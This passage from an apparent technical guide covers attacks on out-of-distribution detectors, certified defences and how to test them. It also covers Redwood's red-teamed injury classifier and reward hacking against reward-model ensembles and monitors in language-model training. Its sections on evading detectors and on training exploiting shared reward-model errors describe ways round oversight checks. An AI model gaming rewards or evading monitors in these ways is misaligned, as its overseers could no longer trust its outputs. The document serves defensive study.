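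Here τ is the value that 95% of familiar images score above, and λ is 0.05. Suppose τ = 5 and two images both have a median of 7. If the first image's scores have a deviation of 0.1, its final score is 5 + 2 · 1.5 = 8. If the second image's scores have a deviation of 0.5, its final score is 5 + 2 · 1.1 = 7.2. An image with a median of 4 keeps a final score of 4 however little its scores vary, because some very unfamiliar images have steadily low scores.

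The median makes an attack harder because the attacker must change the scores of at least half of the noisy copies. More noise gives more protection, but it also makes familiar images harder to recognise. The table shows this trade-off for CIFAR-10, using GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities. Each AUROC is an average over six OOD sets.

| Noise level | No attack | 2/255, raise OOD | 8/255, raise OOD | 8/255, lower ID |
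|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 18.9% | 44.8% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 43.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.1 (the default) | 84.7% | 78.8% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Without smoothing, GEN's AUROC was 3.5% when the attacker raised OOD scores at 8/255. ROSS's 54.3% is a large improvement but little better than guessing, and its FPR95 was 88%. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, ROSS-GEN's AUROC was only about 44% at this radius. The method is more useful against smaller changes. At 2/255, its best version for CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of about 81% and let through about half of the altered images.

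The stability bonus contributed less consistently than the median. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, it reduced GEN's FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it made almost no difference. When ROSS used the energy score on CIFAR-10, adding the bonus to the median lowered AUROC from 87.5% to 84.4%.

ROSS took 11.4 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 9.6 for the maximum softmax probability. The difference is small because the processor can handle the 25 copies at the same time. ROSS would add much more time on a service whose processors are already full, since it still needs 25 times as many calculations.

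### A bound on a small network

Unlike a failed attack, a certified guarantee covers every change within the radius, including those no attack has found. The simplest way to compute one is interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could take. For a layer with weights W and biases b, the limits are

upper = W₊ · (upper inputs) + W₋ · (lower inputs) + b

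lower = W₊ · (lower inputs) + W₋ · (upper inputs) + b

W₊ contains only the positive weights and W₋ only the negative ones. ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

In a small example, a discriminator takes two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and has two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂). Its raw score is g = −2h₁ − h₂, and the probability that the input is familiar is 1/(1 + e^−g). An unfamiliar image has pixel values of 0.5 and 0.3, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1.

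| Quantity | Value for the original image | Limits for every allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 |
| g | −1.5 | −2.4 to −0.8 |
| Probability of "familiar" | 18% | at most 31% |

So no attack within this radius can push the probability above 31%. The actual maximum is 23%. The limit is higher because the method assumes that h₁ and h₂ can both reach their lowest values at once, but h₁ is lowest when x₂ is high and h₂ is lowest when x₂ is low. Such gaps accumulate from layer to layer, so the limits for a deep, ordinarily trained network are usually too wide to be useful. Training has to find parameters that keep them narrow.

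### Certified low confidence

GOOD, the method of Bitterwolf and colleagues, trains a classifier to keep these limits narrow around outliers. For every pair of classes k and l, it computes an upper limit uₖₗ on how far the raw score of class k can exceed that of class l. The confidence anywhere within the radius is then at most

maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−uₖₗ)

With ten classes, if no upper limit on the difference between two class logits exceeds 1, no change to the input within the radius can raise the confidence above 23%. Training lowers the largest of these limits for each outlier, and the radius increases gradually to keep training stable.

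In one example, a network trained with outlier exposure was 15% confident that a photograph of a chimpanzee showed a dog. An attack with a radius of 0.01 raised its confidence to 100%. For the same photograph, GOOD80, a version of the method, guarantees a confidence below 22.7% for every class.

That photograph was an easier case than most. Over all CIFAR-100 images, GOOD80's average limit was 64%, the same as its average confidence on familiar CIFAR-10 images. The 80 in its name means that training enforces the worst-case limit on 80% of the outliers in each batch. GOOD80 exempts the hardest 20% because the outlier collection contains some images of CIFAR-10 classes, and a network forced to be uncertain about those becomes uncertain about familiar images too.

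The certified AUROC is computed as if an attacker had raised the confidence of every OOD image to the proven limit. No attack on OOD images within the radius can therefore push the AUROC below this value. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set and a radius of 0.01.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under attack | Certified AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
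| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD hardly reduces accuracy, but the stricter version is much worse at detecting unfamiliar images that haven't been altered. The method does far better when familiar and unfamiliar images are easy to tell apart. A GOOD100 network trained on house numbers had a certified AUROC of 97.3% on CIFAR-100 images at a radius of 0.03, with an accuracy of 96.3%.

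The bounds become too loose in deep networks, so GOOD has to use fairly shallow ones, which limits its accuracy on harder tasks. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

### Separating the guarantee from the classifier

ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, avoids this restriction by using a separate small discriminator to provide the guarantee. The discriminator estimates q(x), the probability that an input is familiar, and the system combines it with the classifier's probabilities p:

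final probability of class k = pₖ(x) · q(x) + (1/K) · (1 − q(x))

If q is 1, the system uses the classifier's answer. If q is 0, it gives each of the K classes probability 1/K. Since pₖ cannot exceed 1, the final confidence is at most 1/K + (1 − 1/K) · q_max, where q_max is the upper limit on q within the radius. For the small network above, with q_max = 31% and ten classes, confidence cannot exceed 38%, however badly an attacker misleads the classifier.

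Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, so the classifier can be any network. The researchers first train the discriminator, using bounds on the outliers. They then fix its parameters and train the classifier, applying outlier exposure to the combined output. The classifier already has low confidence on unaltered outliers, and the discriminator limits the combined confidence on altered ones, where the classifier may be overconfident.

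For CIFAR-10, training the discriminator took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and training the classifier took a little over four. Accuracy was within 0.2 points of that of outlier exposure in every case. The results below are for a radius of 0.01. Restricted ImageNet is a set of ImageNet animals in nine groups.

| Familiar images | OOD images | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | Certified AUROC |
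|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.0% | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.2% | 76.6% | 17.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 97.3% | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 97.3% | 99.8% | 67.4% |

At a radius of 8/255, three times the one used in training, the certified AUROC in the first row was still 39.2%.

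A certified AUROC near 50% is a weak guarantee, though, because random scores would achieve it under any attack. ProoD's advantage is that it combines a guarantee of about this size with very good detection of unaltered images. The guarantees are even weaker for a developer who needs a fixed threshold, since Meinke and colleagues report that no method, including their own, could guarantee a useful FPR95 on these tasks. For CIFAR-10, the combined system's certificate does not rule out an attacker getting nearly every CIFAR-100 image accepted at that threshold.

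ProoD also fixes the overconfidence on scaled-up inputs that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. It does this by making all the weights in the discriminator's last layer negative, as in the small network above. In that network, multiplying both pixel values by ten changes g from −1.5 to −15, so q falls almost to zero and every class gets a probability close to 1/K. The proof covers almost every direction away from the origin, under a condition that held in every case the researchers checked.

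### How to test a defence

An AUROC measured under attack is only an upper limit on what the defence would achieve against the best attack. A reasonable test has six steps:

1. Attack the score that decides whether the system refuses, through every component that affects it.
2. Raise the scores of OOD images and lower the scores of ID images, first separately and then together.
3. Start from several points within the radius, and add an attack that does not use gradients.
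4. Try images that succeeded against other networks, and continue the search from them.
5. If the defence uses randomness, average the gradient over many random draws.
6. For each image, keep the worst result from all the attacks, and report difficult OOD sets separately from easy ones.

Step 1 matters because an attack on the classifier may leave the detector almost unaffected. OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to the network, had been tested only with an attack on its classifier. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that attack, the detector's AUROC was 81.3%, but it fell to 54.4% when they attacked the detector itself.

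The starting points in step 3 matter more for OOD detectors than for ordinary classifiers. Cautious training makes a network's output nearly constant around outliers, and if every unit in a layer has a negative input, ReLU sets them all to zero and the gradient vanishes. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if a damaging image lies within the radius. Meinke and colleagues therefore started one of their attacks from seven points for each image: a version with reduced contrast, three random points within the radius and three copies with slight noise. They also ran another PGD attack with 500 steps and five restarts on the smaller images, and a gradient-free search with 5,000 queries. To limit computation, they attacked at most 1,000 images from each OOD set.

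For handwritten digits, Bitterwolf and colleagues also started attacks from images with increased contrast, where gradients were more likely to exist, and from the best images found against all the other networks. Without these transferred images, CEDA looked much more robust than it was. Outlier exposure was less affected, although its loss is very similar, so a tester can't tell from the training method whether transferred attacks will matter.

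Transferred attacks also help check the direct attack, which should normally do more damage because it has more information. If it does less damage, it is faulty. The direct attack on ATD passed this check. With both groups altered, ATD's AUROC was 69.3% under the direct attack and between 86.5% and 92.8% under attacks transferred from other detectors.

A certificate is an even better check on an attack, because no attack can push the AUROC below the certified value. For ProoD, the AUROC under attack was within 1.4 points of the certified value on every OOD set in the main results, so the attack was close to the best possible. For GOOD80 on photographs of classrooms, the AUROC was 66.9% under attack and the certified value was 55.2%, so either the bound was loose or a stronger attack exists.

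### Attacking through random noise

The evidence for ROSS is weakest on step 5. In their main tests, Stoica and colleagues computed gradients for the underlying score, such as GEN, rather than for ROSS's own score with its median and stability bonus. They argue that this gives the attacker the most precise direction, because averaging gradients over noisy copies adds random error and doesn't help at ROSS's noise level.

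They did try an adaptive attack with expectation over transformation, which averages gradients over random draws, using five noisy copies and a radius of 4/255. ROSS's AUROC was about three points higher under this attack than under the ordinary one. Attacks without gradients did not reliably lower ROSS's performance at radii up to 8/255.

The adaptive attack's weaker result is not good evidence that ROSS is robust, because a well-run adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as the ordinary one. The attacker can start from the image that the ordinary attack found and keep it unless a better one turns up. Five copies give only a rough estimate of the gradient, and the tested radius was half the largest one in the main results. A more convincing test would use hundreds of copies per gradient, start from the ordinary attack's results and also cover 8/255. A stronger attack could push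 ROSS's AUROC at that radius below the reported 54.3%.

### What certificates leave out

A certificate for a radius of 0.01 covers only images in which no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range. Brightening a whole photograph by 5% of the range changes every pixel by five times that limit. Rotating the car, placing a sticker on it or choosing a different car can change pixels much more. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, nearly perfect detectors failed on house numbers with large changes of this kind.

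The certified AUROC also applies only to the OOD sets it was computed on. GOOD100, trained on handwritten digits with a radius of 0.3, had a certified AUROC of 99.4% on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, 78.0% on pictures of clothing and 3.3% on handwritten letters. Its AUROC on unaltered letters was 99.0%, so a model can detect unaltered outliers well and still have almost no guarantee for altered ones. A developer can compute a bound for any image they have, but not for outliers that no one has thought of.

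Even on a tested set, the figure is an average over starting images. Meinke and colleagues considered measuring the worst case over all OOD images, but rejected it because a single high-confidence image would bring the result close to zero. This is a reasonable objection when comparing methods, but a strong adversary needs only one such image.

The certificates of GOOD and ProoD also cover only attacks that make an unfamiliar input look familiar. They don't prevent an attacker from altering a familiar photograph so that the system refuses it or the classifier mislabels it with high confidence.

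### Guarantees for arbitrary inputs

Learning theory offers a different kind of guarantee, which has no perturbation radius. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), allow an adversary to choose any test inputs at all, with full knowledge of the algorithm, but let the learner abstain. The learner receives n labelled training examples and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs, and proceeds as follows:

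1. Find a classifier h that fits the training examples.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with h on the training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs that remain.
3. Refuse the test inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat step 2 until no such classifier exists.
4. Label the remaining test inputs with h.

The method works because the true labelling rule also fits the training examples. If h were wrong about many of the remaining inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on them, and the search in step 2 would find either that rule or another that disagrees at least as much. Apart from logarithmic factors, the learner accepts and mislabels at most about √(d/n) of the test inputs, and refuses at most about the same share of ordinary inputs. The VC dimension, d, measures how many different labellings the type of classifier can produce. With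 d = 10 and n = 100,000, √(d/n) is 1%.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions:

- The true rule must belong to the chosen type of classifier, and it must give the right answer for the test inputs as well as the training inputs.
- The learner must see the whole batch of test inputs before it answers, or at least a sample from the same source.
- It must be able to carry out the searches in steps 1 and 2 reliably.
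- There must be many more examples than the VC dimension.

Large neural networks do not meet the last two conditions. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and its VC dimension is probably at least as large, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Finding the network that disagrees most with another one is also a hard optimisation problem with no guarantee of success. The theory also does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the learner refuses, so if the adversary sends only cars, the learner is allowed to refuse them all.

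Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, removed the need for a batch with a learner that answers inputs one at a time. An adversary inserts its own inputs among the ordinary ones, and the learner isn't penalised for abstaining on an inserted input. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, its number of errors depends on the VC dimension, as it would without an adversary. If it doesn't, the paper gives a method only for very simple types of classifier, with a VC dimension of 1. Nobody knows the exact distribution of ordinary images or text, so the result doesn't yet provide a practical safeguard for neural networks.

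## When the simple methods are still worth using

A detector that fails against a strong adversary can still prevent most failures in a system that never meets one. Before relying on an OOD detector or a cautious default, a developer should check six conditions:

- Nobody who gains from a failure chooses the inputs. Failure rates measured on random samples then apply to real use, provided the samples resemble what the system will receive.
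- Anyone hostile gets only a few tries, or each try costs them money or reveals who they are. Searching for a failure usually takes many tries.
- An attacker can't see the detector's score or obtain a copy of the detector. The score would reveal whether each change to an input had brought it closer to acceptance.
- The people affected can bear a single failure. Simple methods make failures rarer but don't rule them out.
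- The fallback is cheap, because the detector will also trigger it on harmless inputs.
- Someone can check harmless new inputs and add them to the detector's data. Otherwise false alarms will increase as the inputs change.

The limit on tries and the hidden score matter only if an adversary can send inputs, but the last three conditions matter either way.

### How repeated tries add up

If a detector catches 99% of an attacker's attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

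| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

A detector that caught 99.9% would reduce the last figure to 39%, but an attacker could get back to 99% with about 4,600 attempts.

Closing an account the first time the detector catches an attempt changes the result much more, because the attacker then succeeds only if the first attempt on that account gets through. The chance of that is 1% per account, however many attempts the attacker had planned, so one success takes 100 accounts on average. If each account costs $20, that success costs about $2,000. If each account requires proof of identity, the attacker may not be able to open enough of them.

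The same rule would also close honest users' accounts. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of losing their account. Closing accounts only after three flags reduces this to about 8% but raises the attacker's chance to 3%. Since 8% is still far too high for most services, a person should confirm that an attempt was hostile before the operator closes the account.

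Independence is a strong assumption. Most detectors return the same result for the same input, so a sensible attacker varies the attempts instead of resending a rejected picture. Suppose that one kind of trick in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do. The detector still catches 99% of randomly chosen tricks, but an attacker who tries each kind once is certain to succeed within 100 attempts, whereas 100 independent attempts would give a 63% chance of success. The trick then works every time, for the attacker and for anyone they tell, so closing the attacker's account at that point doesn't stop others from using it.

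An attacker may also be able to practise on a copy of the detector or on a similar network, where the operator sees none of the failed attempts. A cap on tries then offers little protection. Instead of relying on the formula, a developer can pay people to attack the system under the limits real users will face, and count how many succeed.

### What hiding the score achieves

Hiding the score makes each of an attacker's attempts less informative. The attack by Sehwag and colleagues on a commercial moderation service, for example, relied on the probabilities the service returned. If a service returns only "accepted" or "refused", small changes to a clearly unfamiliar picture all produce the same refusal, so the attacker doesn't learn which changes helped.

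Hiding the score gives limited protection. An attacker with one accepted and one refused picture can test mixtures of the two, and ten tests are enough to find a point where the answer changes, with a precision of a thousandth of the distance between the pictures. The AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI warns in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) against relying on secrecy, because researchers have often attacked systems without access to their internals. Hiding the score mainly increases the number of tries an attack needs, so it is most useful with a cap on tries.

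### Measuring robustness by the attacker's time

Even if a safeguard is certain to have some failures, a developer can measure how much work it takes to find one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in 2022 with a classifier that looked for injuries in stories. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, describes it in the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

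A language model was given three sentences of fan fiction and wrote the next one. Any sentence that introduced a new injury counted as a failure, standing in for a catastrophic action by a future AI system. A classifier checked each sentence, and the system generated new ones until the classifier accepted one.

To make the classifier more reliable, the researchers hired contractors to write descriptions of injuries that it would miss, and trained it on these examples. They also had GPT-3, a language model, rewrite examples in several ways. People then labelled the rewritten versions that the classifier had classified as harmless. This produced data faster, because checking an example takes much less time than inventing one.

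The project judged the classifier's reliability by how often it missed an injury in ordinary generated text and how long attackers needed to find a miss. Training on the attacks did not measurably improve the miss rate on ordinary text. It made attacks of the kinds used in training harder, but Ziegler thought that other kinds would probably still work, and called the results "a little bit disappointing". But strict filtering did little harm to the quality of the stories.

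The contractors could see the classifier's score as they edited, so they had more help than an attacker would get from a system that hides it. Attack time is a useful measure when each attack has to start from scratch, but less so if attackers can share a successful text or leave the search to a language model.

### A detector for liver scans

Hospitals and factories often meet the first condition, because their inputs come from patients and machines. In *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) studied a network already in clinical use that outlines the liver in CT scans. They tested several detectors on past scans rather than in clinical use.

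The system runs five networks, each trained on a different selection from the same 2,840 scans, and combines their outlines. The researchers' own detector measures how well these outlines agree. For each pair of networks, it computes the share of points on the liver's surface where the two outlines lie within 2 millimetres of each other. It averages this share over all pairs and flags the scan if the average is low. This adds little computation because the five networks run anyway.

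Three medical readers judged the outlines, and the researchers counted an outline as a failure if most readers thought it needed major editing. The test covered 400 patients from the researchers' own database and 100 whose scans came from 69 sites in seven countries.

| Detector | Failures caught, internal | Good scans flagged, internal | Failures caught, external | Good scans flagged, external |
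|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 7 of 13 | 20% | 2 of 5 | 48% |
| Energy | 4 of 13 | 15% | 0 of 5 | 40% |
| Variation among the five networks' outputs | 10 of 13 | 37% | 5 of 5 | 46% |
| Agreement between surfaces | 13 of 13 | 12% | 5 of 5 | 23% |

The choice of detector mattered a great deal even without an adversary. The softmax and energy scores are the easiest to add to a network, but they missed most failures at the external sites and flagged many good scans.

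With the surface detector, a radiologist would have to check 59 of the 400 internal scans to find all 13 failures, or between four and five scans per failure. At the external sites, the radiologist would have to check between five and six scans per failure. The detector is therefore worth using if missing a failure is worse than having to check about six scans, which seems likely when doctors use the outline to plan surgery.

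The detector caught all 18 failures, but with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as about 85%. It also did worse on the separate 400 patients used to set its threshold. The best threshold there gave a gap of 64 percentage points between the share of failures caught and the share of good scans flagged, compared with 88 points in the internal test. A single radiologist had labelled those 400 patients' scans, and in the later tests this radiologist rated more outlines as failures than the majority did. The detector may therefore miss milder errors that only some doctors would call failures.

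Setting the threshold also required 52 known failures from clinical use. Bennett and colleagues note that finding such cases takes a lot of time, and that a hospital may have to repeat the work whenever it updates the network.

### Detectors on production lines

In a factory, the fallback is often to discard an item or have a person inspect it. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, describe a detector for strips of plastic medicine vials. They trained a network to reproduce images of good vials. It reproduces defects poorly, so a large difference between an image and its copy indicates a problem. The machine has half a second between sets of images.

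The detector checks 60 image patches per strip and rejects the strip if any patch looks wrong. If it wrongly flagged one good patch in a thousand, and these errors were independent, it would reject almost 6% of good strips. A developer therefore has to set the threshold using the false-alarm rate for whole strips, not single patches.

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a particular factory. Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, tested 19 detectors on images of reflective metal parts at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They divided the images into three groups by colouring and trained each detector separately for each group, using only images of good parts. They measured performance with the macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed defects and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

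| Detector | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientAD | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| PatchCore | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| CFlow | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

CFlow was almost the best detector for the first group, but for the second its scores are exactly what a detector would get by flagging every part as defective. Each test set contained only 49 to 58 images, so small differences between detectors mean little, but CFlow's drop is too large to be due to chance.

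Szklarzewski and colleagues responded by leaving the decision to an inspector. Their software highlights suspicious areas, and the inspector accepts, rejects or redraws them. Previously, inspectors looked at each image and typed their findings into a spreadsheet. If the detector fails on a new group of parts, the inspector can still judge them, although people may become less careful if they come to rely on the highlights.

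### Adding harmless inputs to the data

Human review also produces the data needed to reduce false alarms. At Los Alamos, completed inspections become training data for later versions of the detectors. In PatchCore, a nearest-neighbour detector, an expert can directly correct the stored features of good parts. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that one short review session removed a false alarm on images outside the review, while the detector still flagged real defects. In the MOOD benchmark, 20 harmless Swahili conversations were enough to remove most false alarms on that language.

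If someone adds a scratched part to the good examples by mistake, the detector can learn to accept similar scratches. Szklarzewski and colleagues looked for such mistakes by running all 19 detectors on their own training images and sending experts any image that at least six flagged.

Updating the detector's data is riskier when users have something to gain from evading it. An attacker could send a series of odd but harmless inputs, each slightly closer to a harmful one, and wait for reviewers to add them to the data. The operator should therefore test the detector on known harmful inputs after every update.

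### When an optimiser presses on the detector

Even if no person is hostile, a training procedure can act like an adversary, because it searches for high scores much as an attacker would. Developers often train a language model to get higher ratings from a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate each answer. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of answer, training will tend to make the language model produce more of it, which researchers call reward hacking.

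FAR.AI analyses this problem more generally. In its terms, the main system is the one a developer wants to make safe, and a helper is any network that helps to train or check it. The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper's errors and whether its training rewards it for doing so. The ratings below are FAR.AI's subjective judgements.

| How the helper is used | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
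|---|---|---|---|
| It provides a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems help people to judge the main system's work | Medium | High | High |
| The main system imitates examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| A model trained by imitation is extended by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| It audits the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

By this reasoning, an OOD detector is safer as an alarm than as part of the reward. But if developers stop training runs that trigger the alarm and adjust the settings until one passes, they are still selecting for systems that the detector doesn't flag. FAR.AI compares this to researchers overfitting to a test set.

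### Ensembles of reward models

One proposed remedy is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores Rᵢ of k models:

- The mean is (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ.
- The worst case is minᵢ Rᵢ.
- The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

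The following made-up example uses five reward models and λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A poor answer that one model overrates | 9, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| A poor answer that all five overrate | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the answer that exploits one faulty model above the sound answer. The two cautious rules reverse that order, but none of the rules rejects the answer that all five models overrate.

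Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement, both to label the training data for smaller reward models and to measure the final quality. When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules prevented reward hacking completely, even after the researchers had made a quarter of the training labels wrong. With those labels, ensembles improved final quality by about 75% over a single reward model.

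Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced reward hacking but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced quality.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They compared ensembles of reward models that shared their pretraining (the initial training on general text) with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. In one test, a single reward model or an ensemble chose the best of several summaries. A larger model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original system 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a separately pretrained one.

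Even the separately pretrained models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning with such an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the models in the ensemble gave these outputs high scores, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the outputs so far from the preference data that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way.

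The two studies probably differ partly because of how they measured quality. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used a judge that had not learned from the same preference data. Coste and colleagues used a large model to define what counted as a good answer, so their experiment could not reveal errors that this model shared with the smaller ones.

### Why shared errors remain

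Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain both results mathematically. If training maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength λ holds the model close to its original behaviour, the ideal outcome is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability · exp(r/λ)

If the reward model overrates an answer by 2 points, the error multiplies the answer's weight by exp(2/λ). The factor is about 7 for λ = 1 and about 22,000 for λ = 0.2, so a small error becomes serious when the penalty is weak.

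Monteiro Paes and colleagues also proved that, as an ensemble of reward models grows, training on its mean score approaches the result of training on the average reward of all models that the same procedure could produce. With n models, the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models. A large enough ensemble removes the problem if that average reward equals the true reward, but adding models does not remove a bias that they all share.

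More elaborate rules have the same weakness if they depend on disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the worst case and the uncertainty-weighted score from a single formula:

combined reward = −β · log E[exp(−R/β)]

Here E is the average over the possible rewards R for an answer. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the worst case. But if every model scores an answer 6, the formula returns 6 for any β, even if that score is wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes reducing the reward where either the model's estimate or the human preference behind it is uncertain. This would help with a shared error only if the measured uncertainty rises where the error occurs.

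*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that conservative training could even worsen reward hacking on unfamiliar inputs in reasoning models. This counts against the common assumption that a model trained conservatively on fixed data will be safer when it later learns from new answers.

A monitor that recognises reward hacking can also be used in training. *Steering RL Training* tested both reducing the reward for answers that the monitor flags and leaving those answers out of training. Both methods worked when the monitor had ground-truth labels for which answers were hacks, and the resulting models performed at least as well as one trained where hacking was impossible. Unlike that monitor, an OOD detector makes many errors that a model could learn to exploit. A developer who uses a detector in training should therefore keep a second one solely for checking the result, and it should have as little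 as possible in common with the first, including its pretraining.

### Whether detectors should face adaptive attacks at all

Researchers disagree about whether every OOD detector should have to withstand an attack designed against it. Lorenz and colleagues propose four levels of testing:

1. Use strong standard attacks, such as PGD with settings that don't weaken it.
2. Test on large, realistic image collections and several networks.
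3. Plan how to counter attacks on the detector.
4. Test against adaptive attacks.

They recommend the first level for every new detector, even one meant for other purposes. They included the fourth for completeness and do not consider it "the ultimate goal for OOD detectors". One reason to agree is that many detectors face only natural changes. Testing the liver scan detector with an adaptive attack would show nothing about how it handles large cysts. Defences against such attacks also often make detectors worse at detecting ordinary unfamiliar inputs. Requiring every detector to survive adaptive attacks would rule out tools that could help patients now.

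The case for testing detectors against adaptive attacks is that developers rarely control where their detectors are used. A detector built for factory photographs may later be used to moderate uploads from strangers. FAR.AI's analysis divides defences into those that attackers have broken and those that nobody has yet tried hard to break. Lorenz and colleagues themselves write that current post-hoc detectors are not ready for real-world use as long as adversarial examples can defeat them, which is hard to reconcile with treating adaptive attacks as optional.

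An out-of-distribution detector for liver scans would be useful in a hospital whether or not it could withstand a PGD attack, so the test should depend on what the developer claims. A detector offered as protection against hostile users, or used as part of a training reward, needs to be tested with adaptive attacks, because the users or the training process will search for its errors. A detector offered only for natural shift needs tests on real failures from the place where it will be used, and a clear warning against other uses. Standard attacks are a poor compromise between the two kinds of test, because a detector can withstand them and still fail against an adaptive attack.
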